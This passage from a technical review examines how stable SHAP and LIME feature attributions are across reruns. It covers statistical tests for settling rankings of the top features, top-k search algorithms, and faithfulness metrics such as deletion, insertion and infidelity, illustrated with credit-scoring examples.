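| Dataset | Features | Top-three distance above threshold | Leading feature differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 24% | – |
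| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On the first two datasets, most of the changes were near the bottom of the top three. On Give Me Some Credit, which records whether borrowers fell seriously behind on payments, the top feature was not the same in all five runs for 67.7% of the borrowers.

The measures give different results largely because of their thresholds. With ten features, the formula for the Euclidean threshold gives about 0.125, which is equivalent to moving 22% of the total attribution of 0.4 from one feature to another. Few reruns would change an explanation that much. The top-three threshold is below 0.5, the smallest possible nonzero distance, so any change in the set exceeds it. The 49% is therefore how often the top-three sets differed, which is easy to interpret and does not depend on the simulated rankings.

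The simulations are also somewhat arbitrary. Hwang and colleagues chose the central settings to roughly match the variation they had observed, so the thresholds are not an independent standard. They call the thresholds pragmatic yardsticks and do not treat exceeding one as evidence of statistical significance or practical harm.

Using more background rows reduced the differences between runs. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the number from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of differing top-three sets from 49% to 19%, but required 16 times as many model runs. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows reduced the share to zero, as expected when the explainer evaluates every coalition and nothing is left to sample. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of comparisons for the neural networks still differed with all the training rows, because KernelSHAP used only 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions. Because the coalition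 seed did not work in that setting, the study could not separate the effects of the rows and the coalitions on the German Credit result with 100 rows.

Choosing the rows more carefully made less difference. Compress Then Explain (CTE), a method that picks rows to represent the whole dataset, reduced disagreement about the leading feature on Give Me Some Credit from 42.9% to 32.0%.

On Give Me Some Credit, K-means attributions were far from the full-data result for all five types of model, not only for the decision tree whose attributions were stable. The top three features with K-means differed from the full-data top three in 78% to 90% of comparisons. The average Euclidean distance from the full-data result was 0.026 to 0.051, compared with 0.006 to 0.010 with random rows. The figures for tree models are the most trustworthy, because for some neural networks the sampled and full-data runs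 gave different model outputs, by as much as 0.216, so something other than the background had changed.

### A confident prediction with an unstable explanation

Confident predictions don't always have more stable explanations. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions, with a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1, with uncertain ones, between 0.4 and 0.6. The uncertain predictions usually had less stable explanations, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset the pattern reversed for several types of model. This may be because only 6.7% of the borrowers in that dataset defaulted. If most confident predictions are of low risk, their attributions may all be small and close together, so a little noise can reorder them.

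Alice, the rejected applicant from the start of this account, had a predicted probability of bad credit of 0.94. Her five runs gave the following results:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
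| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

The ranges are much wider than the gaps between the medians, and no feature ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs. Alice is an extreme case, however. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features ranked that high in at least four runs.

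A table like this is more useful than a single stability score because it shows which features are uncertain. It also reveals problems that feature selection can cause. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, Hwang and colleagues left KernelSHAP's option to keep only ten features turned on. Two runs typically shared only about five of their ten features, and the top three differed in 78% to 84% of comparisons.

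### Comparing a change with the noise floor

Reruns also help to interpret other changes. If a lender rounds applicants' ages and the attribution for age changes by 0.002, that change means little if rerunning the explanation on the original data often changes it by as much. The usual size of the change between reruns is the noise floor.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, applied this idea to a random forest that predicts income from census data. Patel kept the forest fixed and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age bin. There were three, five or ten bins, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. KernelSHAP and LIME then explained the same 120 predictions before and after binning. The table gives the median change in the age attribution, divided by each method's own noise floor:

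| Age bins | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.23 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 |

KernelSHAP's explanations changed by more than their noise floor in all six conditions, and LIME's in only two. Binning changed at most 5.8% of the predicted classes. The feature rankings also changed little, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.979 with the original explanation. The median overlap of the top three features was complete in every condition.

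Patel proved that binning age in this way has the same effect on KernelSHAP as explaining the unchanged model for a person with the binned age, against background rows with binned ages. The explanations with and without binning therefore estimate different quantities, so KernelSHAP's larger response is not an estimation error.

LIME appears robust partly because it used fewer model runs. KernelSHAP evaluated 1,500 coalitions with 40 background rows each, or 60,000 model runs, while LIME used 5,000. If LIME's noise falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, using 60,000 would lower its noise floor by a factor of about 3.5. Its measured change would then exceed the floor in four conditions instead of two.

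Patel compared the original and binned explanations using the same seed, so much of the noise cancelled out. The noise floor came from runs with different seeds, where it did not cancel. A ratio of 0.06 therefore shows that someone who compared one ordinary run before binning with one after it would be unlikely to notice the effect, but not that binning had no effect on LIME. Averaging the same-seed differences over many seeds and calculating the standard error of that average would test whether a small effect exists.

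### Why the two studies differ on rankings

Hwang and colleagues found widespread changes in the top three features, while Patel found almost none, even between plain reruns. Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the studies summarise their results. A median overlap of 100% means only that the top three agreed in at least half of the cases. On Give Me Some Credit, the median overlap was also 100%, although the top three differed in 49% of comparisons. Rank correlation over all the features can also stay high when the top features change, because a single swap barely affects it.

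The studies also differed in what they changed between runs. Hwang and colleagues drew new background rows for each run, but Patel apparently kept the same 40 rows and changed only the coalitions. If so, Patel's noise floor for KernelSHAP excludes the noise from choosing the rows, and a user who redraws them should expect a higher floor. The models differed too. Hwang and colleagues' highest figures came from a neural network, while Patel used a random forest.

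*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) gives another example of very stable SHAP values. Conti and colleagues ran each explainer 50 times on 50 inputs from each of four datasets. On two of the datasets, SHAP used so many samples that its attributions were practically identical in every run. On the other two, the attributions of the less important features overlapped between runs.

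Their measure shows how far down a ranking a user can trust the order. If p and q are the distributions of two features' attributions across runs, the separation between them is

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}$$

The separation between two attributions is 0 when their distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. The user chooses a minimum separation, and the measure returns the largest k for which every pair among the top k features meets that minimum. For example, if two attributions are normally distributed with means two standard deviations apart, their separation is 0.81. If their errors are also independent, a single run would order them correctly about 92% of the time.

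The distributions would separate with more samples per run but not with more runs, because the measure describes the likely result of a single run. A lender that reports the average of many runs needs a formal test of the averages instead.

### Why five agreeing runs are weak evidence

Suppose one run in five names a different leading feature. The probability that five independent runs all name the usual one is

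$$0.8^5=0.33$$

The lender would see perfect agreement about a third of the time. Ten runs would all agree 11% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to bring the chance of full agreement below 5%.

If five runs all name the same feature, the 95% upper limit on the share of runs that would name another feature is 45%. To bring that limit below 10%, the lender needs 29 runs that all agree.

Rules that allow an exception are also lenient. Hwang and colleagues, offering only an illustration, count a feature as part of an explanation's "stable core" if it ranks in the top three in at least four of five runs. A feature that ranks in the top three in 60% of runs would meet this threshold about a third of the time.

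Five runs are enough to reveal severe instability like Alice's, but not to rule out moderate instability. The attribution values are more informative than a count of which feature came first, because a narrow lead suggests that another run could reverse the order.

### Variation from retraining

Retraining changes the attributions more for some models and datasets than for others. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) retrained models on data from elite leagues and compared their rankings of features by SHAP importance. The average rank correlation between training runs was 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks.

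Attributions are often unstable for correlated features, because equally good models can rely on either one. According to *The Attribution Impossibility*, which feature in such a pair ranks higher after retraining is no more predictable than a coin flip. The paper proposes averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models, but the average describes the ensemble rather than the model that made the decision.

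The choice of measure can also determine which model looks most stable. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained models to predict whether medical supplies would travel by air or by surface transport. They repeated the whole process 20 times for each model and compared all 190 pairs of feature rankings. Across all 47 features, logistic regression was the most stable, with a rank correlation of 0.917, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree ensembles. But the ensembles had the most stable top five. On average, two runs of gradient boosting had four to five of their top five features in common, while two runs of a small neural network had about three. Most of the 47 features had almost no influence, and noise in their order lowered the ensembles' overall correlation.

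The freight study does not show how much of this variation came from training randomness, because each repetition also used a new split of the data, explained a different sample of 100 shipments and ran KernelSHAP again. Fitting logistic regression to the same data normally gives the same coefficients, so nearly all of the variation in its explanations must have come from these other changes.

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, build the variation into the ranking itself. Their method draws a random sample of the training data with replacement, refits the model, and calculates SHAP values for the rows that the sample left out. It adds up the absolute SHAP values for each feature and repeats the process many times. The score for feature j is

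$$\text{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

where P₀ⱼ is the share of refits in which the feature's total is zero, mⱼ is the median of the nonzero totals, and sⱼ is the standard deviation of all the totals. Suppose two features are never zero. One has a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so it scores 50. The other has a median of 12 and a standard deviation of 6 and scores only 24, although it is usually more important.

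Xiang and colleagues tested the score on simulated data with 600 rows and 1,000 features, ten of which carried a real signal. Eight of those ten ranked in the top 12 with either 1,000 refits or 10, but the lowest ranked 85th with 1,000 refits and 317th with 10. A single SHAP run put five in the top 12, by the ranks in the paper's table, and gave the strongest signal a score of zero. That zero is suspicious because the same feature had a nonzero score in all 1,000 refits. The single run used an ordinary split into training and test data, so the number of runs may not be the only reason the results differ.

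RoSHAP ranks features across a whole dataset and many models, so it suits a scientist choosing which genes to test in the laboratory but does not help a lender explain one decision. It also does not measure the explainer's sampling noise. For tree models, the SHAP values can be exact and still vary because each refit uses different data. Running more refits gives a more precise estimate of sⱼ but does not make it smaller.

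### Stability claims need a model and a method

A stability result for one explanation method may not hold for another. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays. They measured how much each network's heatmaps changed between an early stage of training and the end. The score is the area that both heatmaps highlight divided by the area that either highlights, so 1 means no change. To exclude changes that came from corrected mistakes, they used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

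| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both use gradients to highlight regions of an image, but they combine the gradients differently. InceptionV3 was the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. The experiment covers only two related methods, and further training may have changed what the networks relied on, so some of the changes in the explanations may be accurate. Even so, the results show that a claim that a network has stable explanations is incomplete unless it specifies the explanation method.

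Elangovan and Ting want papers that claim general stability to test at least two methods. They also accept claims explicitly limited to one method, which usually suit a lender better. If applicants will only receive KernelSHAP explanations, the stability of LIME is irrelevant to them. The claim should also state the budget and the source of variation. For example, a lender could report that KernelSHAP ranked the same feature first for applicant 1042 in 27 of 30 runs on the March credit network, with 2,000 coalitions and 100 newly drawn background rows per run.

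## Testing whether the order of the top features is settled

Two features can change places between runs even when each attribution looks precise. The user has to compare the difference between their attributions with the noise in that difference to tell whether their order is settled. Such tests limit how often a user reports a wrong order, but they often settle only the first one or two places.

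### Why separate confidence intervals are not enough

Suppose income has an attribution of 0.120 and debt 0.107, each with a standard error of 0.004. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.112 to 0.128 and from 0.099 to 0.115. They overlap, so many readers would call the order uncertain. But the order depends on the standard error of the gap:

$$\operatorname{SE}(\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j)=\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\phi_i,\hat\phi_j)}$$

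The standard error of the gap between two features' attributions depends on how their errors are correlated. A positive correlation reduces it because the errors partly cancel, and a negative correlation increases it. For the order to be settled at the 5% level, the gap has to be at least 1.96 times its standard error.

| Correlation between the errors | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | Settled? |
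|---|---|---|---|
| +0.9 | 0.0018 | 7.3 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.0057 | 2.3 | Yes |
| −0.9 | 0.0078 | 1.7 | No |

The separate intervals are the same in all three rows.

The test must also account for the user choosing the leader after seeing the results. A one-sided test at the 5% level, which requires a gap of 1.645 standard errors, is correct for a feature named beforehand. But if two features are tied, one still comes out ahead in every run, and the user tests whichever one it is. Either feature can then be falsely declared the leader, so the error rate doubles to 10%. Requiring a gap of 1.96 standard errors brings it back to 5%.

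Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker (2025) explain in *Gaussian Rank Verification* why the requirement need not be stricter when there are more features that could win. Only one feature can win a given run, so if the chance of a false claim is at most 5% whichever feature wins, it is at most 5% overall.

### One test for the order and one for the set

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, turned this idea into two procedures for attributions. Both compare pairs of features. Let z be the gap between the leader and feature j, divided by the gap's standard error. The p-value for that pair is

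$$p_{1j}=\frac{1-\Phi(z_{1j})}{1-\Phi(c_{1j})}$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function and c is the smallest z at which the leader would still have come first, given the other estimates. The numerator is the ordinary one-sided p-value. The denominator corrects for the leader having won, and it is never more than one half, so the correction at least doubles the p-value.

Sood (2025), in *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure*, proved that for independent estimates the decision only requires checking whether the smallest z exceeds 1.96.

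To test the order at the 5% level:

1. Sort the features by their estimates.
2. Compare the first feature with every feature below it. If every z exceeds 1.96, first place is settled.
3. Compare the second feature with every feature below it, and continue down the list.
4. Stop at the first failure, and report how many places are settled.

To test the top-k set:

1. Choose k before looking at the results.
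2. Compare each of the top k features with each feature outside the set.
3. If every z exceeds 1.96, the set is settled, although the order within it may not be.

In each case, the chance of declaring something settled that is wrong is at most 5%. For example, suppose four attributions are independent, each with a standard error of 0.015, so that a gap has to exceed 0.042:

| | Income | Debt | Savings | Loan size |
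|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Income is settled in first place because it leads debt by 0.08. Debt leads savings by only 0.02, so the order test stops there. The top-three set would be settled because savings leads loan size by 0.15, but the top-two set would not.

Testing the leader against only the runner-up can confirm the wrong leader when some features' estimates are noisier than others. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example with five estimates in which the noisiest has the highest true value by a small margin. In one plausible run, it ranks below third. The test against the runner-up then gives a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹, but the test against the noisiest estimate gives 0.42. In this example, testing against only the runner-up confirms the wrong leader at least 34.4% of the time at a nominal 5% level.

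Both procedures assume that the estimates are unbiased, normally distributed and independent, with known variances. Normality is reasonable for averages over many samples. The variances are usually estimated too, which matters when there are few runs. With standard errors from ten runs, a cutoff of 1.96 gives an error rate of about 8% for a single pair, and keeping the rate at 5% requires a cutoff of 2.26. To rank features by absolute size, Goldwasser and Hooker reverse the sign of the negative estimates, which works as long as the signs of the top features are not in doubt.

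### How many samples a pair of features needs

Independence holds for Shapley sampling, the one-feature-at-a-time form of permutation sampling, because it draws separate random orderings for each feature. Each sample takes two evaluations. If σ² is now the variance of a single sample, Goldwasser and Hooker's formula for the number of samples per feature is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)$$

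In the three-feature loan example, payment history (A) leads savings (B) by 0.05, and their variances are 0.0147 and 0.0189. The formula gives (1.96/0.05)² × 0.0336, which rounds up to 52 samples per feature.

That number gives an even chance of success, because a new run is as likely to show a gap below 0.05 as above it. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a buffer of about 10%, but this raises the chance to only 54%. Replacing 1.96 with 2.80 in the formula raises it to 80% and requires 106 samples per feature.

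Goldwasser and Hooker also offer a version that divides the samples in proportion to the two variances, and they leave the best division as an open problem. Both of their versions need the same total number of samples. By standard sampling theory, it is better to divide independent samples in proportion to the standard deviations. If these are 0.10 and 0.30, this takes 20% fewer samples than either version.

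### When features share the same samples

Ordinary permutation sampling uses the same orderings to credit all the features, so the errors in their attributions are not independent. In the loan example, whichever of payment history and savings enters later gets the whole 0.30 from their interaction, so an ordering that raises one feature's credit lowers the other's. The correlation between their credits is −0.97, and the variance of the difference is 0.0658 instead of the 0.0336 expected under independence. With this larger variance, the same calculation gives 102 orderings, or 207 for an 80% chance of success.

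If two features were tied but had the same variances and correlation as these, a test that ignored the correlation would wrongly rank one above the other in about 16% of runs instead of 5%.

KernelSHAP also uses the same coalitions for every feature, yet Goldwasser and Hooker found that their tests kept to the chosen error rates with it. The number of features probably explains much of the difference. KernelSHAP's attributions always add up to a fixed total, so if d features have equally large errors, the average correlation between two of those errors is −1/(d − 1). The datasets in the experiments had 12 to 30 features, so this average would be between −0.09 and −0.03, and assuming independence would understate the standard error of a typical gap by only a few percent. Independence is still not a safe assumption for every pair, because the errors of two features with a strong interaction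 can have a much larger negative correlation.

Goldwasser and Hooker considered tests that allow for correlation but rejected them because they required an even stronger assumption. Sood's test solves this problem for the top-k set. It uses the standard error of each gap, including the covariance, and is valid for any known covariance. The user can declare the set settled whenever the smallest z-score for a gap between a member and a non-member exceeds 1.96. A cautious user can check the order of the top three features by testing the top-one, top-two and top-three sets, each at a third of the error rate.

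With permutation sampling, the standard error of the gap between two features is the standard deviation of their difference in credit across orderings, divided by √n, where n is the number of orderings. If the orderings are paired, the two differences in each pair are averaged first, and n is the number of pairs. In the loan example, pairing cuts the variance of the difference from 0.0658 to 0.0017, so it helps far more than adding orderings.

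### Why sampling until a test succeeds causes errors

Repeating a failed test with more samples raises the chance that noise will produce a false leader. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that, typically, someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value with no limit on the sample size is certain to get a false positive eventually. If two features are tied, 50 evenly spaced checks at the 5% level produce at least one false leader in about 32% of runs.

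Goldwasser and Hooker propose two algorithms that sample until the top features are settled. SPRT-SHAP uses KernelSHAP and keeps all its samples, but it requires stronger evidence. It adapts the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. At each check, it computes how likely the data would be if the leading feature were really ahead, and divides this by how likely they would be if it were not. It accepts the lead as real when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, where α is the permitted error rate and β is a second setting. The experiments use β = 0.2, so for α = 0.05 the ratio has to reach 16.

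When the runner-up is the closest rival, this amounts to requiring a gap of about 2.63 standard errors instead of 1.96, which takes about 1.8 times as many samples. The stricter threshold reduces the problem but does not remove it. Wald's guarantee applies to hypotheses that specify the gap in advance, whereas SPRT-SHAP uses the gap it has just observed. The noise between two tied features will eventually exceed any fixed number of standard errors. With 50 checks, the error rate would be roughly 8% instead of 5%.

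StableSHAP uses Shapley sampling. When a pair of features fails the test, StableSHAP discards all the samples for those two features, uses the formula to estimate how many they need, and draws that many new ones. It keeps the samples for the other features. Chance differences in the discarded samples therefore cannot affect the next test. But each test of a tied pair still has a 5% chance of wrongly ranking one feature above the other, so the chance of an error over two attempts is 9.75%.

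A user can avoid both problems by using a pilot run only to choose the sample size, then testing once on new samples. Someone who wants up to three attempts can run each test at a third of the error rate, again on new samples. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes confidence sequences for unlimited checking. These intervals remain valid at every sample size at once, but they need more samples to settle the same gap.

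### How often the top features could be settled

Goldwasser and Hooker tested their methods on neural networks trained on five datasets. For each dataset, they chose 30 inputs and explained each one 50 times. They counted a run as an error if the method returned a wrong order or set of top features as settled. The table shows the highest error rate for any input.

| Method | Permitted 5% | Permitted 10% | Permitted 20% |
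|---|---|---|---|
| Tests after Shapley sampling | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| Tests after KernelSHAP | 4% | 6% | 12% |
| StableSHAP | – | 10% | 20% |
| SPRT-SHAP | – | 0% | 8% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the tests are conservative on ordinary inputs. If every input had a true error rate of 5%, the highest observed rate among 30 inputs would almost certainly have exceeded 4% by chance.

The evidence for StableSHAP and SPRT-SHAP is weaker, because the results include only inputs on which the algorithm finished successfully in at least 90% of runs. This excludes many inputs whose top features have similar attributions, where the wrong feature is most likely to be ranked first. The reference ranking was also the most common one in the 50 runs rather than an exact ranking.

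The tests often confirmed little of the ranking. On German Credit, with KernelSHAP's default of 2,088 coalitions for 20 features, they could not confirm even the top feature's rank at the 5% level for over 25% of inputs. The median input had one confirmed rank, and the best input had six at the most lenient level. An earlier method that corrects for every pairwise comparison tended to confirm even fewer.

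Within its limit of 50,000 samples, SPRT-SHAP could often determine which features were in the top five, but almost never their order. StableSHAP did better because it takes more samples for features whose attributions are close together. For one person in the census data, marital status ranked first by such a wide margin that it needed only the initial 100 samples. With the same total number of samples, ordinary Shapley sampling misranked the top features more often than StableSHAP did.

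The same approach works for LIME, where Goldwasser and Hooker adapted S-LIME's test by using a stricter level at each selection step.

### Algorithms that search for the top-k set

A lender that has to give reasons for rejecting an applicant may need only the set of top features, not their exact values. *SHAP@k*, by Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023), saves samples by allowing a small tolerance ε. Each feature it returns should have a Shapley value no more than ε below that of the feature that truly ranks kth.

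The algorithm compares the lowest lower confidence limit among the current top k features with the highest upper limit among the rest. If the upper limit is at most ε above the lower one, it stops. Otherwise it draws more samples for those two features only. For the top four features on German Credit, with ε = 0.005, this took 27,982 model evaluations, compared with 397,607 when every interval had to be narrower than ε. However, the algorithm checks ordinary confidence intervals after every step, so its stated error rate is not strictly guaranteed either. The stated error rate in the experiment was one in a million, which left a large margin.

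In 2025, Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier, in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, made the comparison itself less noisy. Their method, CMCS, works as follows:

1. Pick a coalition size from 0 to d with equal probability, then a random coalition of that size.
2. Evaluate the coalition.
3. For each feature, add it if it is absent or remove it if it is present, and evaluate the result.
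4. Credit each feature with the difference that its presence makes, and average over many draws.

Each draw takes d + 1 evaluations and measures all the features against the same coalition, so errors the features share cancel when one estimate is subtracted from another. In the loan example, the variance of the difference between payment history and savings is 0.0242, so the formula gives 38 draws, or 152 evaluations. Using 102 unpaired orderings takes 408 evaluations, and using 52 separate samples for each of the two features takes 208.

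CMCS@K combines this with *SHAP@k*'s way of choosing features and stopping. Kolpaczki and colleagues compared the two on ten problems, with k = 5, ε = 0.0005 and a permitted error rate of 1%. The table shows the average number of evaluations for four of them. The German Credit problem is to explain a model's overall accuracy, and the others are to explain single predictions.

| Problem | Features | *SHAP@k* | CMCS@K | All coalitions |
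|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 20 | 21,939 | 16,437 | 1,048,576 |
| Census income | 14 | 18,464 | 14,406 | 16,384 |
| Photographs | 14 | 135,851 | 108,267 | 16,384 |
| Film reviews | 14 | 626,346 | 568,261 | 16,384 |

CMCS@K needed fewer evaluations on all four, but the last column matters more. With 14 features, computing exact Shapley values takes 16,384 evaluations and settles the ranking completely. Software should therefore switch to exact computation when a search is likely to need more evaluations than that. CMCS@K does save evaluations on German Credit, where computing every coalition would take over a million.

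These algorithms search for the highest signed values. That suits a lender who wants to know which factors most increased an applicant's risk, but finding the attributions with the largest absolute values requires a modified method.

*Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (Chen, Tang and Allen, 2025) introduced RAMPART, a method for ranking features across a whole dataset. It fits many models to small random subsets of rows and features, averages the ranks, drops the lower half of the features and repeats. In simulations with ten informative features, it ranked them more accurately than SHAP or permutation importance. It does not require normally distributed estimates, but it assumes no ties among the top k features. Because it fits new models, it cannot explain a decision made by an existing model.

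### What to report when features are tied or the budget runs out

Two features may still differ in importance when the test fails to separate them. In the four-feature example above, debt leads savings by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.022 to 0.062, so savings could be slightly ahead or debt well ahead. Settling the order would take about 4.3 times as many samples for an even chance of success, and about nine times as many for an 80% chance. If the lender cannot draw that many, it should report that income ranks first and that the order of debt and savings is unresolved.

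Rank ranges do this compactly. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) calculates them from the pairs of features that pass a test corrected for multiple comparisons. A feature's best rank is one more than the number of features clearly above it, and its worst rank is the total number of features minus the number clearly below it. In the example, income has rank 1, debt and savings both have the range 2–3, and loan size has rank 4.

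If two target attributions are exactly equal, an algorithm that stops only when it finds a strict order will run until it reaches its limit or makes an error. The lender can avoid this by setting a tolerance. If it decides in advance that gaps below 0.01 do not matter, it can call two features practically tied once the whole interval for the gap lies between −0.01 and 0.01.

Some estimates also tie exactly, for example when a model has only a few possible outputs. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows that an earlier rank test did not handle ties for first place properly. Software that breaks such ties by column order gives the same ranking in every run, but the order of the tied features is arbitrary.

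Shortening or lengthening the list until the set test succeeds gives the test several chances, so its error rate no longer holds. A user who wants the results to determine the list's length can use the order test, which allows for this.

If a lender reaches its sampling limit and the order of two features is still unsettled, it should report the gap between their attributions, the standard error of that gap, the number of samples, and the number of times it checked. It should not pick the most convenient order from its runs.

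### Testing many explanations

A 5% error rate applies to one explanation. If a lender tests 1,000 applicants whose top two features are tied, it should expect to wrongly rank one feature above the other for about 50 of them. With 20 such applicants, the chance of at least one such error is 64%.

Errors can also make up more than 5% of the rankings that pass the test. Suppose the top features are tied for 400 of 1,000 applicants, and 20 of those 400 rankings pass by chance. If 180 of the other 600 pass correctly, 20 of the 200 rankings that pass, or 10%, are wrong.

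The right correction depends on which error rate matters. To keep the chance of even one false ranking among 1,000 below 5%, the lender can test each at 0.005%. The gap must then exceed 4.06 standard errors, which takes about 4.3 times as many samples. *Max-Rank* (2023) describes a less strict alternative, which is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of errors among the results that pass. This suits an auditor who reviews many explanations and can tolerate a few mistakes.

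The usual method for controlling this rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 times its position divided by m, and accepts every ranking up to that point. Its standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive dependence. Explanations that share randomly drawn background rows may not meet this requirement, because one unusual draw affects them all. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a version based on e-values, an alternative to p-values, works under any dependence.

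## Scoring explanation methods by changing the input

Two estimators of the same quantity can be ranked by their error against a reference value, but methods that estimate different quantities cannot. If LIME assigns 0.12 to the feature "savings" and SHAP assigns it 0.20, both numbers may be exact values of what each method estimates. Researchers therefore compare such methods by faithfulness, which they measure by changing the input and checking how well each attribution predicted the model's response. The ranking often depends on how the test changes the input, and the scores also have sampling noise.

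### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two popular tests for explanations of image classifiers. Deletion removes features in order from most to least important and records the model's output after each step. Insertion starts with all features removed and restores them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly under deletion and rises quickly under insertion.

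Let S_k be the top k features in the ranking. Averaging each curve over its steps gives

$$\text{deletion}=\frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d}v(D\setminus S_k),\qquad \text{insertion}=\frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d}v(S_k)$$

A lower score is better for deletion and a higher score is better for insertion. Features that lower the output have negative attributions and should come last in the ranking, so the ranking should use signed rather than absolute values. For images, software usually replaces many pixels per step with a single colour or a blur.

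In the three-feature loan example, ranking payment history (A) or savings (B) first gives these results:

| Ranking | Deletion curve | Average | Insertion curve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.80, 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.550 |
| B, A, C | 0.80, 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.525 |

Removing either payment history or savings lowers the output from 0.80 to 0.40, so the two features tie under deletion. Payment history ranks higher under insertion because adding it alone raises the risk more than adding savings alone.

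Both curves depend only on the order of the attributions, not their sizes. Any three numbers that rank the features in the same order score the same as the exact values of 0.317, 0.267 and 0.017. Testing the order may be enough for a lender that sends applicants a ranked list of reasons, but a lender that tells an applicant that payment history accounts for about half of the extra risk needs a test of the sizes too.

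### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed such a test. It subtracts a random change I from the input x and compares the drop in output that the attribution φ predicts with the actual drop:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

A lower score is better. In this formula, φ is a rate per unit of change, like a gradient. Shapley values are total contributions, so in their case, I is a list of zeros and ones that marks the removed features, and the predicted drop is the sum of those features' attributions. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing the two kinds of attribution separately.

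The table shows the scores of two attributions for the loan example, the exact Shapley values and occlusion. Occlusion gives each feature the drop in output when only that feature is absent. The drops are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.

| Features removed together | Shapley values | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0083 | 0 |
| Two | 0.0139 | 0.0167 |
| All three | 0 | 0.0400 |

Occlusion, by definition, gives the exact effect of removing a single feature, but it counts the interaction between payment history and savings twice when both features are removed. Doubling every Shapley value would not change the deletion and insertion curves, but it would raise the infidelity in the first row from 0.0083 to 0.0244.

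### Tests that share a method's perturbation

The table also illustrates a common objection to these scores, that a method does well when the test changes the input the way the method does. Yeh and colleagues proved that the best attribution under infidelity is occlusion if the test removes one feature at a time, and approaches the gradient as changes to single features become very small. If the test draws coalitions with KernelSHAP's weights and the attributions must sum to the correct total, the best attribution is the Shapley values.

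Their experiments followed the same pattern. When the test removed square patches from handwritten digits, an attribution optimised for square patches had an infidelity of 0.46, compared with 1.20 for KernelSHAP and 1.88 for integrated gradients. When the test used Shapley-style removals, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

Deletion and insertion tests have the same problem. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of setting features to zero, should in theory do best when the test tracks changes in the predicted probability. The paper instead counts how often the predicted class flips, which may weaken this advantage. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that directly optimises the area under the deletion and insertion curves, so a good score on those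 curves is weak evidence that the method is better in general.

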